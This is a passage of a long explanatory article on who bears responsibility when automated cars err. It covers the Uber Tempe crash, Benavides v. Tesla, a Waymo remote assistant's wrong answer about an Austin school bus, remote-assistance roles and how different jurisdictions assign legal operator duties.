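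One of Elish's main examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Control-room staff made it worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and early news coverage blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of an important water level, and the staff had to infer it from the level in another tank, which misled them. She makes a similar argument about Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its airspeed sensors and the pilots failed to recover from a stall. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on that aircraft.

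The pattern is not universal. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine to give patients massive overdoses, and the blame fell on the manufacturer. Elish points out that those accidents came to light slowly and that the technicians could have learned of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain. She expects moral crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised accident.

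News sites replayed the video of Vasquez, the safety driver, looking down. Within days, Tempe's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that Vasquez could face charges. Uber had decided to program a one-second pause before emergency braking, disable the Volvo's own automatic braking and have Vasquez work alone. She had no say in those decisions, but prosecutors charged only her.

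Vasquez had control over the car in its final seconds, since she could disengage the automation instantly by braking or steering. Nobody had given her false information. The staff at Three Mile Island misread the plant while trying to do their jobs, whereas Vasquez wasn't looking at the road. She had accepted a clear duty to watch and had completed at least three weeks of training for it, including practice with dummy pedestrians on a closed course. She also had to record events on a tablet, but that task had not occupied her since the start of the lap.

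Experiments on vigilance suggest that even a conscientious person will miss things when watching a reliable machine, and the NTSB called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of complacency. Complacency explains a wandering mind better than it explains a television show that was already playing when the car reached the public road. The risk of complacency does count against Uber, because a company that relies on human vigilance should expect it to fail sometimes, and Uber had already caught 18 people breaking the phone rules.

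Elish's idea therefore fits the prosecution better than the crash itself. It was fair to hold Vasquez responsible for a duty she could have performed and didn't. But the criminal case left out Uber's part in making such a lapse likely and in removing safeguards that might have kept it from being fatal. Elish was writing mainly about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. She also published before the NTSB's final findings, which divided the causes much more evenly than the early headlines had.

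### Benavides v. Tesla

A criminal court either convicts a defendant or doesn't, but a civil jury can divide fault by percentage. A federal jury in Miami divided fault this way in August 2025, in a case about another driver who was looking down because of a phone.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone, bent to look for it, and went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports that the car ran a stop sign and a red light and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

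The jury put 33% of the fault on Tesla and 67% on McGee. It awarded about $43 million in compensatory damages against Tesla and $200 million in punitive damages. Electrek (2026), a news site that covers electric cars, reports that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial.

McGee was still the driver because Autopilot was a Level 2 system. Tesla argued that he was solely to blame, according to the law firm Horvitz & Levy's *Florida district court judge denies Tesla’s posttrial motions* (2026). The jury found him mostly to blame but still held Tesla partly responsible, despite his duty to watch.

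The comparison with Tempe is imperfect. McGee was a customer, while Vasquez was an employee whose main job was to watch, so her duty was clearer than his. But Uber also had more power over her than Tesla had over McGee, since it could review her on camera, discipline her and put a colleague in the next seat. A jury that reasoned in the same way might well have given Uber more than a third of the fault. Still, one verdict is weak evidence of how others would decide, and this one may be overturned.

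Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to throw out the verdict or order a new trial. She refused in a decision made public on 20 February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" the verdict. Tesla then appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit.

Several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla on 9 July 2026. A coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) asked the court to vacate the verdict and to reject any duty on carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) also argued for reversal. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to vacate the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. That limit would cut the $200 million in punitive damages to roughly $128 million but leave the division of fault unchanged. The Chamber's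 case page lists the appeal as pending.

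## Waymo's remote assistants and the Austin school bus

Vasquez and McGee were sitting in the driver's seat when their cars crashed. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, runs robotaxis with nobody in that seat, but the cars can send questions to remote assistants in offices hundreds or thousands of miles away. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped near a school bus and sent an assistant a question about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while students were boarding.

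Nobody was hurt. Waymo calls the people who answer such questions remote assistants and maintains that they advise but never drive. The Austin incident is hard to classify this way because recognising a school bus is an ordinary part of driving.

### Remote drivers and remote assistants

SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard behind the six levels of driving automation, also names the roles that people can have. Four of these roles can belong to someone outside the car:

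- A remote driver performs some or all of the dynamic driving task or the fallback in real time, without sitting at the car's own controls. This person may be very close. Someone who holds down a key-fob button while the car parks itself, and watches for people in its path, is a remote driver.
- A fallback-ready user is qualified to drive and ready to respond when a Level 3 system asks for someone to take over. A remote fallback-ready user who takes over becomes a remote driver.
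- A dispatcher puts a driverless vehicle into service by switching on its automation.
- A remote assistant gives information or advice to a driverless vehicle that has met a situation it cannot manage, so that it can continue its trip. The automation still does all the driving.

One person can switch between these roles during a trip but holds only one at a time. J3016 doesn't call any of these roles the operator and deliberately leaves that word undefined. It defines "operate" as performing the entire dynamic driving task, which either a human driver or an automated system can do.

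In her 2021 interview with SAE International, Wendling, the committee's chair, called separating remote driving from remote assistance one of its "thorniest issues". Her example was a driverless car that is stuck behind a double-parked vehicle and can pass only by crossing a double yellow line into the oncoming lane. The car signals a person in an operations centre. If the design relies on that person to take over driving, the system is Level 3 at most. If the person only advises the car and the automation can always reach a safe stop by itself, the system can be Level 4. A company that wants to call its cars Level 4 therefore has a reason to describe its staff's work as advice.

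The industry's own guide, from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2023), describes remote assistance as guidance "without direct control of the vehicle". In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) summarizes the guide on behalf of Aurora, a driverless truck company that helped write it, stating that remote assistance "cannot perform safety-critical functions like the dynamic driving task".

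### How a Waymo car asks for help

When a Waymo car encounters an ambiguous situation, its software sends a request, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed without help. A matching system passes the request to a free assistant who has a certificate for that type of question. The assistant looks at the situation, answers, and then waits in a pool for a request from any other car. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey, who questioned seven companies in February 2026, the exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average. The software controls the car throughout, and Waymo says the software resolves the vast majority of its questions before an answer arrives.

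The assistants don't watch the cars between requests, so Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) rejects a comparison with airline dispatchers, who follow a flight from start to finish.

Remote assistants answer questions ranging from whether a car is empty or clean to which path it should take around an obstacle. A senior group, the Event Response Team, works only in the United States and deals with collisions, police and towing. The NTSB reported that after a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, California, an assistant in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later gave the car directions to the curb. The software had already braked and stopped the car by itself.

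Waymo's letter doesn't describe what an assistant sees. In one of J3016's examples, the assistant looks through the vehicle's cameras. The robotaxi company Zoox says its assistants can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and can see what the software plans to do next. Motional, another robotaxi company, lets its assistants use the exterior cameras and sensors but gives them nothing from inside the cabin. Waymo's assistants presumably have some view of the interior, since they check whether cars are clean.

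Waymo designs its software to reject unsafe path suggestions and says it tests this ability before every software release. Its letter cites a video in which the car delays taking an assistant's suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it. Once the road clears, the car backs up, the assistant proposes merging again, and the car merges. In this example, the software can check the suggestion against its own sensor data. An assistant's answer to a factual question is harder to check, because inconclusive sensor data may be what prompted the question.

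### The school bus on East Oltorf Street

The NTSB released its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), on 3 March. At about 7:55 a.m., the bus stopped in the right westbound lane of an undivided street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

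Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent its question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed in the lane next to the Waymo car. An assistant in Novi replied "No", and the Waymo car set off past the bus while the stop arms were still extended. The car behind it did the same.

Five human drivers also passed the bus, in violation of Texas law, which suggests that the mistake isn't unique to remote assistance. But nobody had asked those drivers directly about the bus, and the Waymo car was behaving better than they were until it received the remote assistant's answer.

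The preliminary report doesn't cover why the assistant answered wrongly, how long the answer took, or what the assistant's screen showed. The incident happened in daylight and clear weather, so poor visibility is an unlikely explanation. Assistants start every request without knowing what happened before it, like Bainbridge's plant operators answering an alarm. Waymo measures them on handling time as well as correctness, which may encourage quick answers.

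Waiting would have done little harm, because school bus stops are short and the car was empty and already stopped. A more cautious design could require a second assistant to agree before the car treats a possible school bus as harmless, or keep the car stopped while its cameras detect an extended stop arm.

The bus incidents began before January. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an evaluation in October 2025. In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update it had finished installing on 17 November, eight weeks before the Austin car passed the bus.

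The fix does not seem to have ended the problem. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, because most of the incidents it had counted came after the update. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the defect could cause cars to pass a school bus "after initially slowing or stopping", as happened on East Oltorf Street. NHTSA will try to find out what caused the later incidents. If wrong answers from assistants caused some of them, updating the driving software alone may not be enough.

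Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The lack of citations is fairly good evidence for Austin, where school buses carry cameras that record passing cars, but weak evidence for cities where somebody has to witness the violation. The NTSB is also examining an Austin incident from 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. In September 2026, the NTSB still labelled its account of the January incident preliminary and had not determined a probable cause.

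The assistant in Novi could give only one answer, but Waymo could make decisions for the whole fleet. The safety researcher Phil Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running, and that Waymo refused. Waymo could have agreed, or put safety drivers in the cars during those hours, but no assistant could have made either decision.

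### Was the assistant driving?

Classifying a vehicle as a school bus with active signals is part of the dynamic driving task, so the assistant appears to have done part of the driving. Yet J3016 gives a very similar case as an example of remote assistance. A driverless car stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and instructs the car to proceed.

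In *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* (2021), Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues found it unclear how to categorise a remote assistant's help with classifying objects. They reasoned that an assistant may classify an object but cannot pass the classification to the automation, because classifying objects is part of the automation's own task. For their survey, they grouped such help with remote assistance.

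J3016 counts only real-time functions as part of the dynamic driving task, which may exclude the assistant's answer, because a stopped car that can safely wait doesn't depend on anyone's reflexes. On this reading, the assistant supplied a fact and the software did all the driving, including setting off and steering past the bus. J3016 also says that a person who merely creates conditions for the automation to respond to is not a remote driver, such as a police officer who announces over a loudspeaker that a stop sign should be ignored. The Waymo assistant's role is much the same, since the answer is one more piece of information for the software to process.

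British definitions lead to a similar result. BSI (2023), the UK's standards body, defines remote driving as steering, braking, removing a brake, accelerating, or monitoring the road in order to make immediate safety-critical interventions. The assistant did none of these directly, although telling a stopped car that there is no active school bus has nearly the same effect as removing a brake. BSI also excludes immediate safety-critical interventions from remote assistance, but a reply to a stationary car is hardly immediate.

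Waymo can also cite a 2025 audit by the certification company TÜV SÜD, which included a visit of several days to one of Waymo's centres. The auditors checked whether the remote assistants' work counted as assistance rather than driving, and found that Waymo's practices followed the consortium's guide. The audit is reasonable evidence that Waymo's staff don't steer cars remotely, but it doesn't help much with a question about a school bus, because the companies that employ remote assistants wrote the guide.

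In *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, Koopman disputes Waymo's view of the role and argues that "driver or assistant?" is the wrong question. He distinguishes six roles, two of which matter most here. A supervisor has to watch the machine and notice when to intervene. A decider only has to answer the machine's questions, such as whether a traffic light is red or green, but must answer with due care. Software with enough confidence to act would not need to send a question, so the decider's answer must be able to change what the vehicle does.

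Waymo's partial reply is that its cars sometimes ask remote assistants for input even when they could confidently proceed. Koopman argues that the reason for asking doesn't matter if a different answer would have changed what the car did. In Austin the car was stationary before the assistant answered and moving afterwards, which strongly suggests that the answer made the difference. Koopman also objects to calling the computer "responsible", which he describes as "accountability laundering", because a computer isn't a legal person and owes nobody a duty of care.

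Waymo probably has the better argument that the assistant wasn't a "driver". The assistant couldn't steer or brake, had no duty to watch the road, and was involved for only a few seconds. But the assistant could still have had some responsibility for safety. Koopman's role of decider fits the case better than either "driver" or Waymo's idea of an adviser whose advice the car can ignore, because it makes the assistant responsible for the one thing they controlled.

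That duty is much narrower than the one Vasquez had. It also depends on what the company provides, since an assistant with a blurred image or a confusing question may give a wrong answer without being careless. Koopman warns against scapegoating people for a badly designed system, which is close to Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone. Waymo immediately withdraws an assistant's certification after a mistake and requires retraining, which may correct carelessness but won't fix a misleading screen.

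### Senator Markey's inquiry

Senator Edward J. Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, sent 14 questions to each of seven companies on 3 February 2026. His office published the findings on 31 March as *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). The "operators" in the title are remote assistants. Motional objected that it didn't use any "Remote Assistance Operators", only "Remote Vehicle Assistance". Nuro called its software "the only driver and operator of the vehicle" in driverless mode.

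The table combines figures from the companies' letters with figures they later gave Markey's staff. The delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way between the car and the assistant, excluding the time the assistant takes to think.

| Company | Where assistants work | Can staff drive the car remotely? | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | No | Not given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | No | 100–140 ms; worst case 500 ms |
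| Motional | Nevada | No | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | United States | No | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Yes, at up to 10 mph | Not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | No, but see below | Median 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | United States | No | Worst case 333 ms |

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene. Waymo called the figures trade secrets and added that the raw number of requests is not very informative, because the software resolves most of them on its own. That is a fair objection to one of Markey's questions, but he had also asked what proportion of sessions led to human input that changed the car's driving plan. That figure would have avoided the problem, and Waymo withheld it too. Motional came closest to answering, reporting that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for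 about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now. Without the total number of interactions, nobody outside the company can tell how much less help its cars need.

Markey's report is weaker on delay. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no research or federal standard has set a limit for remote assistance. A delay that short could make a remote driver brake too late and hit someone, but it usually does no harm when an assistant is responding to a stopped car, provided the car checks the road again before moving. Delay does matter if the scene has changed since the car sent its images, though Zoox says its cars would not act on guidance that the change had made unsafe.

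The report's most specific complaint about qualifications is that about half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and need a Philippine driving licence rather than an American one. Waymo says it trains them in local US road rules and keeps the most complex tasks for its American staff. At Motional, the only assistants without a US licence are a few people who cannot get one because of a physical disability. That exception seems sensible, since a person who can't drive may still be very good at judging a scene on a screen.

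Markey asks in his report whether the assistant in the Austin incident had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had given the assistant outdated information. The assistant was in Michigan, so a foreign licence is an unlikely explanation. Waymo's median one-way delay from its US centres is 150 milliseconds, far too short to explain the assistant's answer if the connection was working normally. The NTSB hasn't published the delay in this incident, so a connection fault remains possible. It isn't clear that requiring US licences or faster connections would have prevented the incident. To answer correctly, the assistant only had to recognise a school bus with its lights flashing and its stop arms out, which requires no knowledge of Texas law.

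The report is more convincing when it uses Austin to question the companies' claim that their cars ignore dangerous advice. The Waymo car acted on a wrong answer and broke the law. The companies' assurances are mostly about refusing a dangerous path, such as one that would hit a cyclist, which is a different ability from detecting a wrong factual answer. Markey (2026) urged NHTSA to investigate remote assistance across the industry.

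Tesla was the only company to say that its staff may drive a car remotely, which it described as a last resort. A remote assistant can take control only if the car is moving at 2 mph or less and the automation grants access, and cannot then drive faster than 10 mph. This allows Tesla to move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. In J3016's terms, an employee who takes control stops being a remote assistant and becomes a remote driver. A fast connection and driving skill then matter much more, even at 10 mph, because a car moving at that speed can still injure a pedestrian.

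Waymo has a tool that comes close to this line. If a car has stopped in a lane beside the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained member of the Event Response Team can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle. Waymo doesn't regard this as remote driving and says it has never used the tool outside training. But a person who decides when the car moves and in which direction is closer to driving it than the assistant who misjudged the school bus was. A mistake at 2 mph would probably do less damage, though.

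### How many cars can one assistant serve?

In February 2026, Waymo had a fleet of about 3,000 vehicles and about 70 remote assistants on duty at any given time, including the Event Response Team, or roughly 43 vehicles for each assistant. Whether that is too many depends on how often the vehicles need help and how long each request takes.

Research on human–robot interaction expresses this as a formula for fan-out:

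fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person must spend on it before it can work alone again. If a robot can work alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, one person can look after ten robots by helping each in turn while the other nine work.

A fan-out of 43 requires neglect time to be 42 times interaction time. If each request took 20 seconds of an assistant's time, which is consistent with Waymo's "seconds", each car would have to run for at least 14 minutes between requests. If each request took a minute, the car would have to run for 42 minutes.

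The ratio of 43 cars per assistant is misleading in several ways. Many of the 3,000 cars are parked, charging or being cleaned at any moment. Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles a week, or nearly 24,000 miles an hour across the fleet. At an average speed of 15 to 20 mph, including stops, about 1,200 to 1,600 cars are moving at a typical moment, which is 17 to 23 for each assistant. But some of the 70 assistants may be busy with a collision for an hour, and not all of them are certified for every type of question. The assistants also share one pool of requests and see a car only when it sends one, so no one at Waymo supervises 43 cars, or even 20.

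Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* treats the ratio of assistants to cars as proof that the cars handle the vast majority of situations without asking for human input. It contrasts Waymo with China, where regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles. The ratio does show that people aren't secretly driving the cars, since 70 people can't drive over a thousand cars at once. But it doesn't show that requests are rare. If each request took 20 seconds, 70 assistants working nonstop could answer about 2.1 million a week, or roughly five for each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly trips. The true number is probably much lower, but it can only be confirmed with intervention rates, which Waymo withholds.

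The formula also assumes that requests arrive at different times. That assumption failed in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected about 130,000 customers and knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an assistant for confirmation first. Waymo said that its cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in these requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service.

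By a rough calculation, 70 assistants who take 20 seconds per request can answer 210 requests a minute. If 300 arrive each minute, the queue grows by 90 a minute. After ten minutes, 900 requests are waiting, and a new one would wait more than four minutes for an answer. On an ordinary day, the same assistants might be idle much of the time. The average ratio of cars to assistants is almost useless for judging this risk, because one event can make hundreds of cars need help at once.

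After the power cut, Waymo said it would give its cars more information about outages so that they could cross junctions with unlit traffic lights more decisively. In the formula's terms, this lengthens neglect time. It also removes a human check, so the cars have to be right more often on their own. Zoox instead tracks how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, brings in more of them or reduces the number of robotaxis available. That should work when demand builds gradually, but it would help less in a sudden power cut, when the cars that need help are already stopped at junctions.

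## Who drives a driverless car in law

The assistant in Michigan who gave the wrong answer about the Austin school bus wasn't in the car, didn't own it and couldn't steer it. Traffic law usually assumes a driver who must obey the rules, pay fines for breaking them and compensate anyone injured by the driver's carelessness. When the driver's seat is empty, lawmakers must assign those duties to someone else. California's statute treats the person who switches the system on as the operator. Texas treats the system itself as the operator and sends the ticket to its owner or the company running it. Germany requires a human supervisor with statutory duties, and Britain plans to hold companies responsible.

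### California: whoever engages the system

California's Vehicle Code treats the person in the driver's seat of an autonomous car as its operator or, if nobody sits there, whoever "causes the autonomous technology to engage" (section 38750, reprinted in the California Legislature's *AB1777*). The legislature added this section in 2012, when it allowed companies to test autonomous cars with a driver on board.

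In a robotaxi with no driver, the first candidate for operator is the passenger, who taps a destination and sets the car moving. The California DMV rules exclude the passenger, because someone who only enters a destination "does not engage the technology". The DMV's rules already contained that wording before 2026. The exclusion is sensible, because a person in the back seat can't judge whether the car is fit to drive. But the statute outranks the rules, and a passenger who climbed into the driver's seat would apparently become the operator.

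Under the earlier rules, the "remote operator" was also an obvious person to fill the statutory role, being a licensed human who "engages and monitors the autonomous vehicle". The 2026 rules replaced the remote operator with the remote driver and the remote assistant, and neither definition mentions engaging the technology. A dispatcher puts the car into service, and the rules list dispatching as a form of remote support but require no licence or training for it. California therefore regulates the staff who help a car during its trip more closely than the dispatcher, who best fits the state's own definition of the operator.

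The operator could also be the company. The Vehicle Code's general definition of "person" includes corporations, so a court could decide that Waymo, rather than one of its dispatchers, causes the technology to engage. That would probably be the better result, since the company decides when and where its cars run. But the definition doesn't settle the question, and asking who engaged the technology covers only the start of the trip. Someone who switched a car on at 6 a.m. may have gone home by the time the car encounters a school bus.

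### Remote drivers and remote assistants after April 2026

California adopted its new rules on 28 April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Under these rules, as in J3016, a remote driver performs "part or all of the dynamic driving task" or the fallback in real time, while a remote assistant can "provide information or advice" but not drive. The assistant may also give the car new goals or tell it that it needs to reach a minimal risk condition.

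The two jobs have very different entry requirements:

| Requirement | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| DMV permit | Yes | No |
| Driving licence | Valid for the type of vehicle and held for three years | Valid |
| Driving record | At most one violation point and no at-fault injury crash in three years; no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten | No requirement |
| Training | Basic training, then certification for each type of task | Basic training, then certification for each type of request |
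| Fatigue | Company must describe how it will manage the risk | No requirement |

California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies these requirements to commercial services as well as tests. Unlike J3016, it requires the fallback-ready user of a Level 3 system to sit in the driver's seat.

An earlier draft would have required permits for remote assistants too, and California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains why the department dropped that requirement. Companies objected that the proposed roles didn't match industry standards, and the department rewrote both definitions to follow J3016. Commenters also argued that assistants don't perform the driving task or the fallback, so they don't need a permit meant to let the department check driving records. The department agreed and added that individual permits would be a burden because these employees may change jobs often.

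The argument about driving records is fairly strong, because a clean record is weak evidence that someone can recognise a school bus on a screen, and training for that task is probably more useful. But a permit would also have let the state bar a careless assistant from the work. Under the final rules, the company must remove an assistant who no longer meets the requirements, and the main requirement is a certificate that the company itself issues. The last comment period closed on 5 February 2026, almost a month before the NTSB published its preliminary findings on the Austin incident.

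The final wording also understates the power of the assistant, who does more than advise the car, even if the software works the brakes. The California DMV's April 2025 draft allowed an assistant to "provide a command to achieve a minimal risk condition". The adopted definition changed the command to an alert. Yet the same rules require every assistant to be able to immobilise the car and bring it to a controlled stop in its path. When a car gets stuck in a traffic lane, the company must report how the car got moving again, and one of the permitted answers is "moved by command issued by the remote assistant".

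The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing in June, reports that the department accepts foreign driving licences. Waymo's assistants in the Philippines can therefore meet the licence requirement, which was one of Senator Markey's concerns. The paper also notes that remote drivers of heavy trucks may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour shift, but remote drivers of ordinary cars have no limit on their working hours.

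California sets no maximum number of cars per assistant, but a company must describe how it decides the number of assistants that must be available, and give the average and maximum delay in communications. The rules for emergencies are stricter. From 1 July 2026, companies that apply for, renew or change a driverless permit must certify that staff who understand the car's situation will answer emergency officials within 30 seconds. During San Francisco's power cut in December 2025, according to the Assembly's paper, city dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent 53 minutes on hold on one call. The time limit gives companies a reason to plan for a day when hundreds of cars need help at once, though it doesn't itself add staff.

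### A ticket without a fine

California police can also send a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer when a car breaks a traffic law in autonomous mode. In these rules, "manufacturer" includes a company that adds self-driving technology to a car made by another company, as Waymo does. The adopted rules allow these notices from 1 July 2026, although the Assembly's paper gives the date as 1 January.

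After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers, and the DMV depends on the company to report it. The company must do so within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks the notice as urgent because the driving seemed dangerous. An officer who doesn't stop the car instead sends copies of the notice to both the company and the DMV.

The notice carries no specified penalty. A human driver who passes a school bus illegally can expect a fine and may lose their licence after enough violations. Under *California Vehicle Code section 38752*, a notice doesn't create a presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company can dispute what happened. That protection is reasonable when one officer has seen one event, but it means a notice by itself requires little from the company beyond paperwork.

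A series of notices could lead the DMV to reduce a company's fleet, restrict its hours or area, or require a person in the car. Under the previous rules, the DMV's only formal option was to suspend or revoke a permit, which it rarely did. In August 2023, after several incidents involving Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, the department had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet. The new restrictions make it easier to respond to a pattern of violations before somebody gets hurt, but the rules don't set the number of notices that triggers them.

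The form is also incomplete. An officer must record the violation, time, place and licence plate, and confirm that the automation was on. The form does not require the officer to record whether a remote assistant had just advised the car, and an officer at the roadside would have no way of knowing. The DMV can ask the company for more data, but unless it does, its records will not show whether bad advice or bad software caused the violation.

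### Texas: the system is the operator

In 2017, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2205* made the owner of an automated driving system the vehicle's operator while the system was engaged, but "solely for the purpose of assessing compliance" with traffic and vehicle laws. Under the legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, passed in 2025, "the automated driving system is the operator of the vehicle" instead. The 2025 bill also replaced "solely" with "including", so the system may be the operator for other legal purposes too.

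Because software can't pay a fine, the Texas statute directs the citation to the car's owner or, if the car runs under a state authorisation, to the company that holds it. A company needs an authorisation to carry passengers or goods without a human driver, and each day it operates without authorisation is a separate criminal offence. According to Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, the state could enforce this requirement from 28 May 2026. Florida treats the automated driving system, when engaged, as the operator under traffic law, while North Carolina makes the registered owner responsible for a driverless car's moving violations.

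This approach has a practical advantage over California's, because a police officer can find the owner or authorisation holder without investigating who switched the car on. It also covers the whole trip. But the wording leaves a gap for Level 3 cars, which need a person ready to take over. An engaged Level 3 system becomes the operator, yet the rule on who receives the citation covers only Levels 4 and 5. In California, the person in the driver's seat would be the operator of the same car.

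The Texas law defines a "human driver" as a natural person "in an automated motor vehicle", so even someone steering from an office would fall outside the definition. Its only reference to remote staff is a requirement that emergency services can reach a "fleet support specialist", but it does not require that person to have training or a licence.

The larger uncertainty is who pays for injuries. A person who sues after a crash normally has to show that somebody was careless, and software owes nobody a duty of care, a problem Koopman called "accountability laundering". *H.B. No. 5117* (Hopper, 2025) would have made the system's manufacturer the operator "solely for the purpose of determining liability in the event of a collision". The automated vehicle rules that the legislature adopted in S.B. 2807 contain no such provision. An injured person can still sue the companies under ordinary law,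 for example by arguing that the car was defective, but being the car's "operator" doesn't decide who pays.

### Germany: a human supervisor with four duties

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless cars in approved areas. Section 1d creates the *Technische Aufsicht*, or technical supervisor. This must be a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle while it is operating and approve driving manoeuvres for it. A company can't fill the role, but the vehicle's keeper, usually the company running it, must make sure somebody does.

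The supervisor isn't the driver and doesn't have to watch continuously. Section 1e requires the car to handle its driving task without permanent supervision. If it could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must first put itself into a minimal risk condition. It then proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge it. Section 1f gives the supervisor four duties:

- assess a proposed manoeuvre and release it if the data allow a judgement and the manoeuvre wouldn't endanger traffic;
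- deactivate the autonomous driving function without delay when the car signals that this is necessary;
- assess the car's signals about its own technical condition and take any safety measures needed;
- contact the passengers without delay if the car enters a minimal risk condition, and take the measures needed to make the scene safe.

Each duty begins with something the car does, so the supervisor depends on the alerts working, as Bainbridge's plant operators did. German law deals with part of this risk by requiring the car to stop safely if it loses its radio link or reaches the limits of its system. The car must also reject a manoeuvre the supervisor specifies if it would endanger people. The statute doesn't limit how many cars one person can supervise.

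The qualifications are far stricter than California's. The ordinance that accompanies the Act, as issued in 2022, required the supervisor to have an engineering degree or a state-certified technician's qualification in a relevant field, such as mechanical, automotive or electrical engineering. The supervisor also needed training on the vehicle, a suitable driving licence and a record showing they were reliable. An engineering background helps with interpreting a warning about a failing sensor, but less obviously with deciding whether a bus has stopped for children, which an experienced bus driver might do better. The requirement seems designed for the technical part of the job, although mistakes about traffic are the most likely to hurt someone.

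Germany introduced separate rules for remote driving in December 2025. Under those rules, a person who steers the car from a control room is legally a driver.

### Britain: the companies behind the car

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 treats close supervision of a car as part of driving it. Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving of the vehicle". A car with a safety driver like Vasquez would fail this test, however well its software drove. BSI had made a similar change the year before. Its 2022 definition of a remote driver described someone able to perform the driving task from out of sight, and its 2023 version added people who only watch the road in order to intervene at once.

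The Act then creates three roles. An authorised self-driving entity, probably the carmaker or software developer, has "general responsibility" for making sure the car continues to drive safely and legally. The government must set safety principles for such cars that aim for at least the standard of "careful and competent human drivers". If a car makes journeys with nobody inside who could take control, a licensed operator must also oversee it. This company must detect and respond to problems during the journey, which would include employing people like Waymo's assistants. One company can hold both of these roles.

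The third role is the user-in-charge, a person who is in the car and in a position to take control but "is not controlling it". This person is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself, such as speeding or running a red light. They still have a driver's other duties, including having insurance, keeping the car roadworthy, making sure children wear seat belts and staying fit to drive. They must respond when the car signals them to take over. If they don't, their immunity ends when the time allowed runs out. McGee wouldn't have qualified in Florida, because his Tesla's Autopilot required him to watch the road throughout.

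When an authorised car does something that would be an offence if a human driver did it, this is a traffic infraction under the Act, and the regulator can investigate the companies. It can fine them, suspend the authorisation, or order them to correct the problem or compensate the people affected. Giving the regulator false safety information is a crime, and so is withholding safety information.

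Most of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is not yet in operation. It received royal assent on 20 May 2024, but its authorisation and licensing schemes depend on further regulations, and the government plans to implement it fully in the second half of 2027. In June 2025, ministers brought forward pilots of taxi-like and bus-like services to spring 2026, using a separate permit scheme in the same Act. Until the government begins authorising vehicles, no driver can claim the immunity of a user-in-charge, and nobody knows how a regulator will divide blame between a developer and an operator.

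### One school bus, four laws

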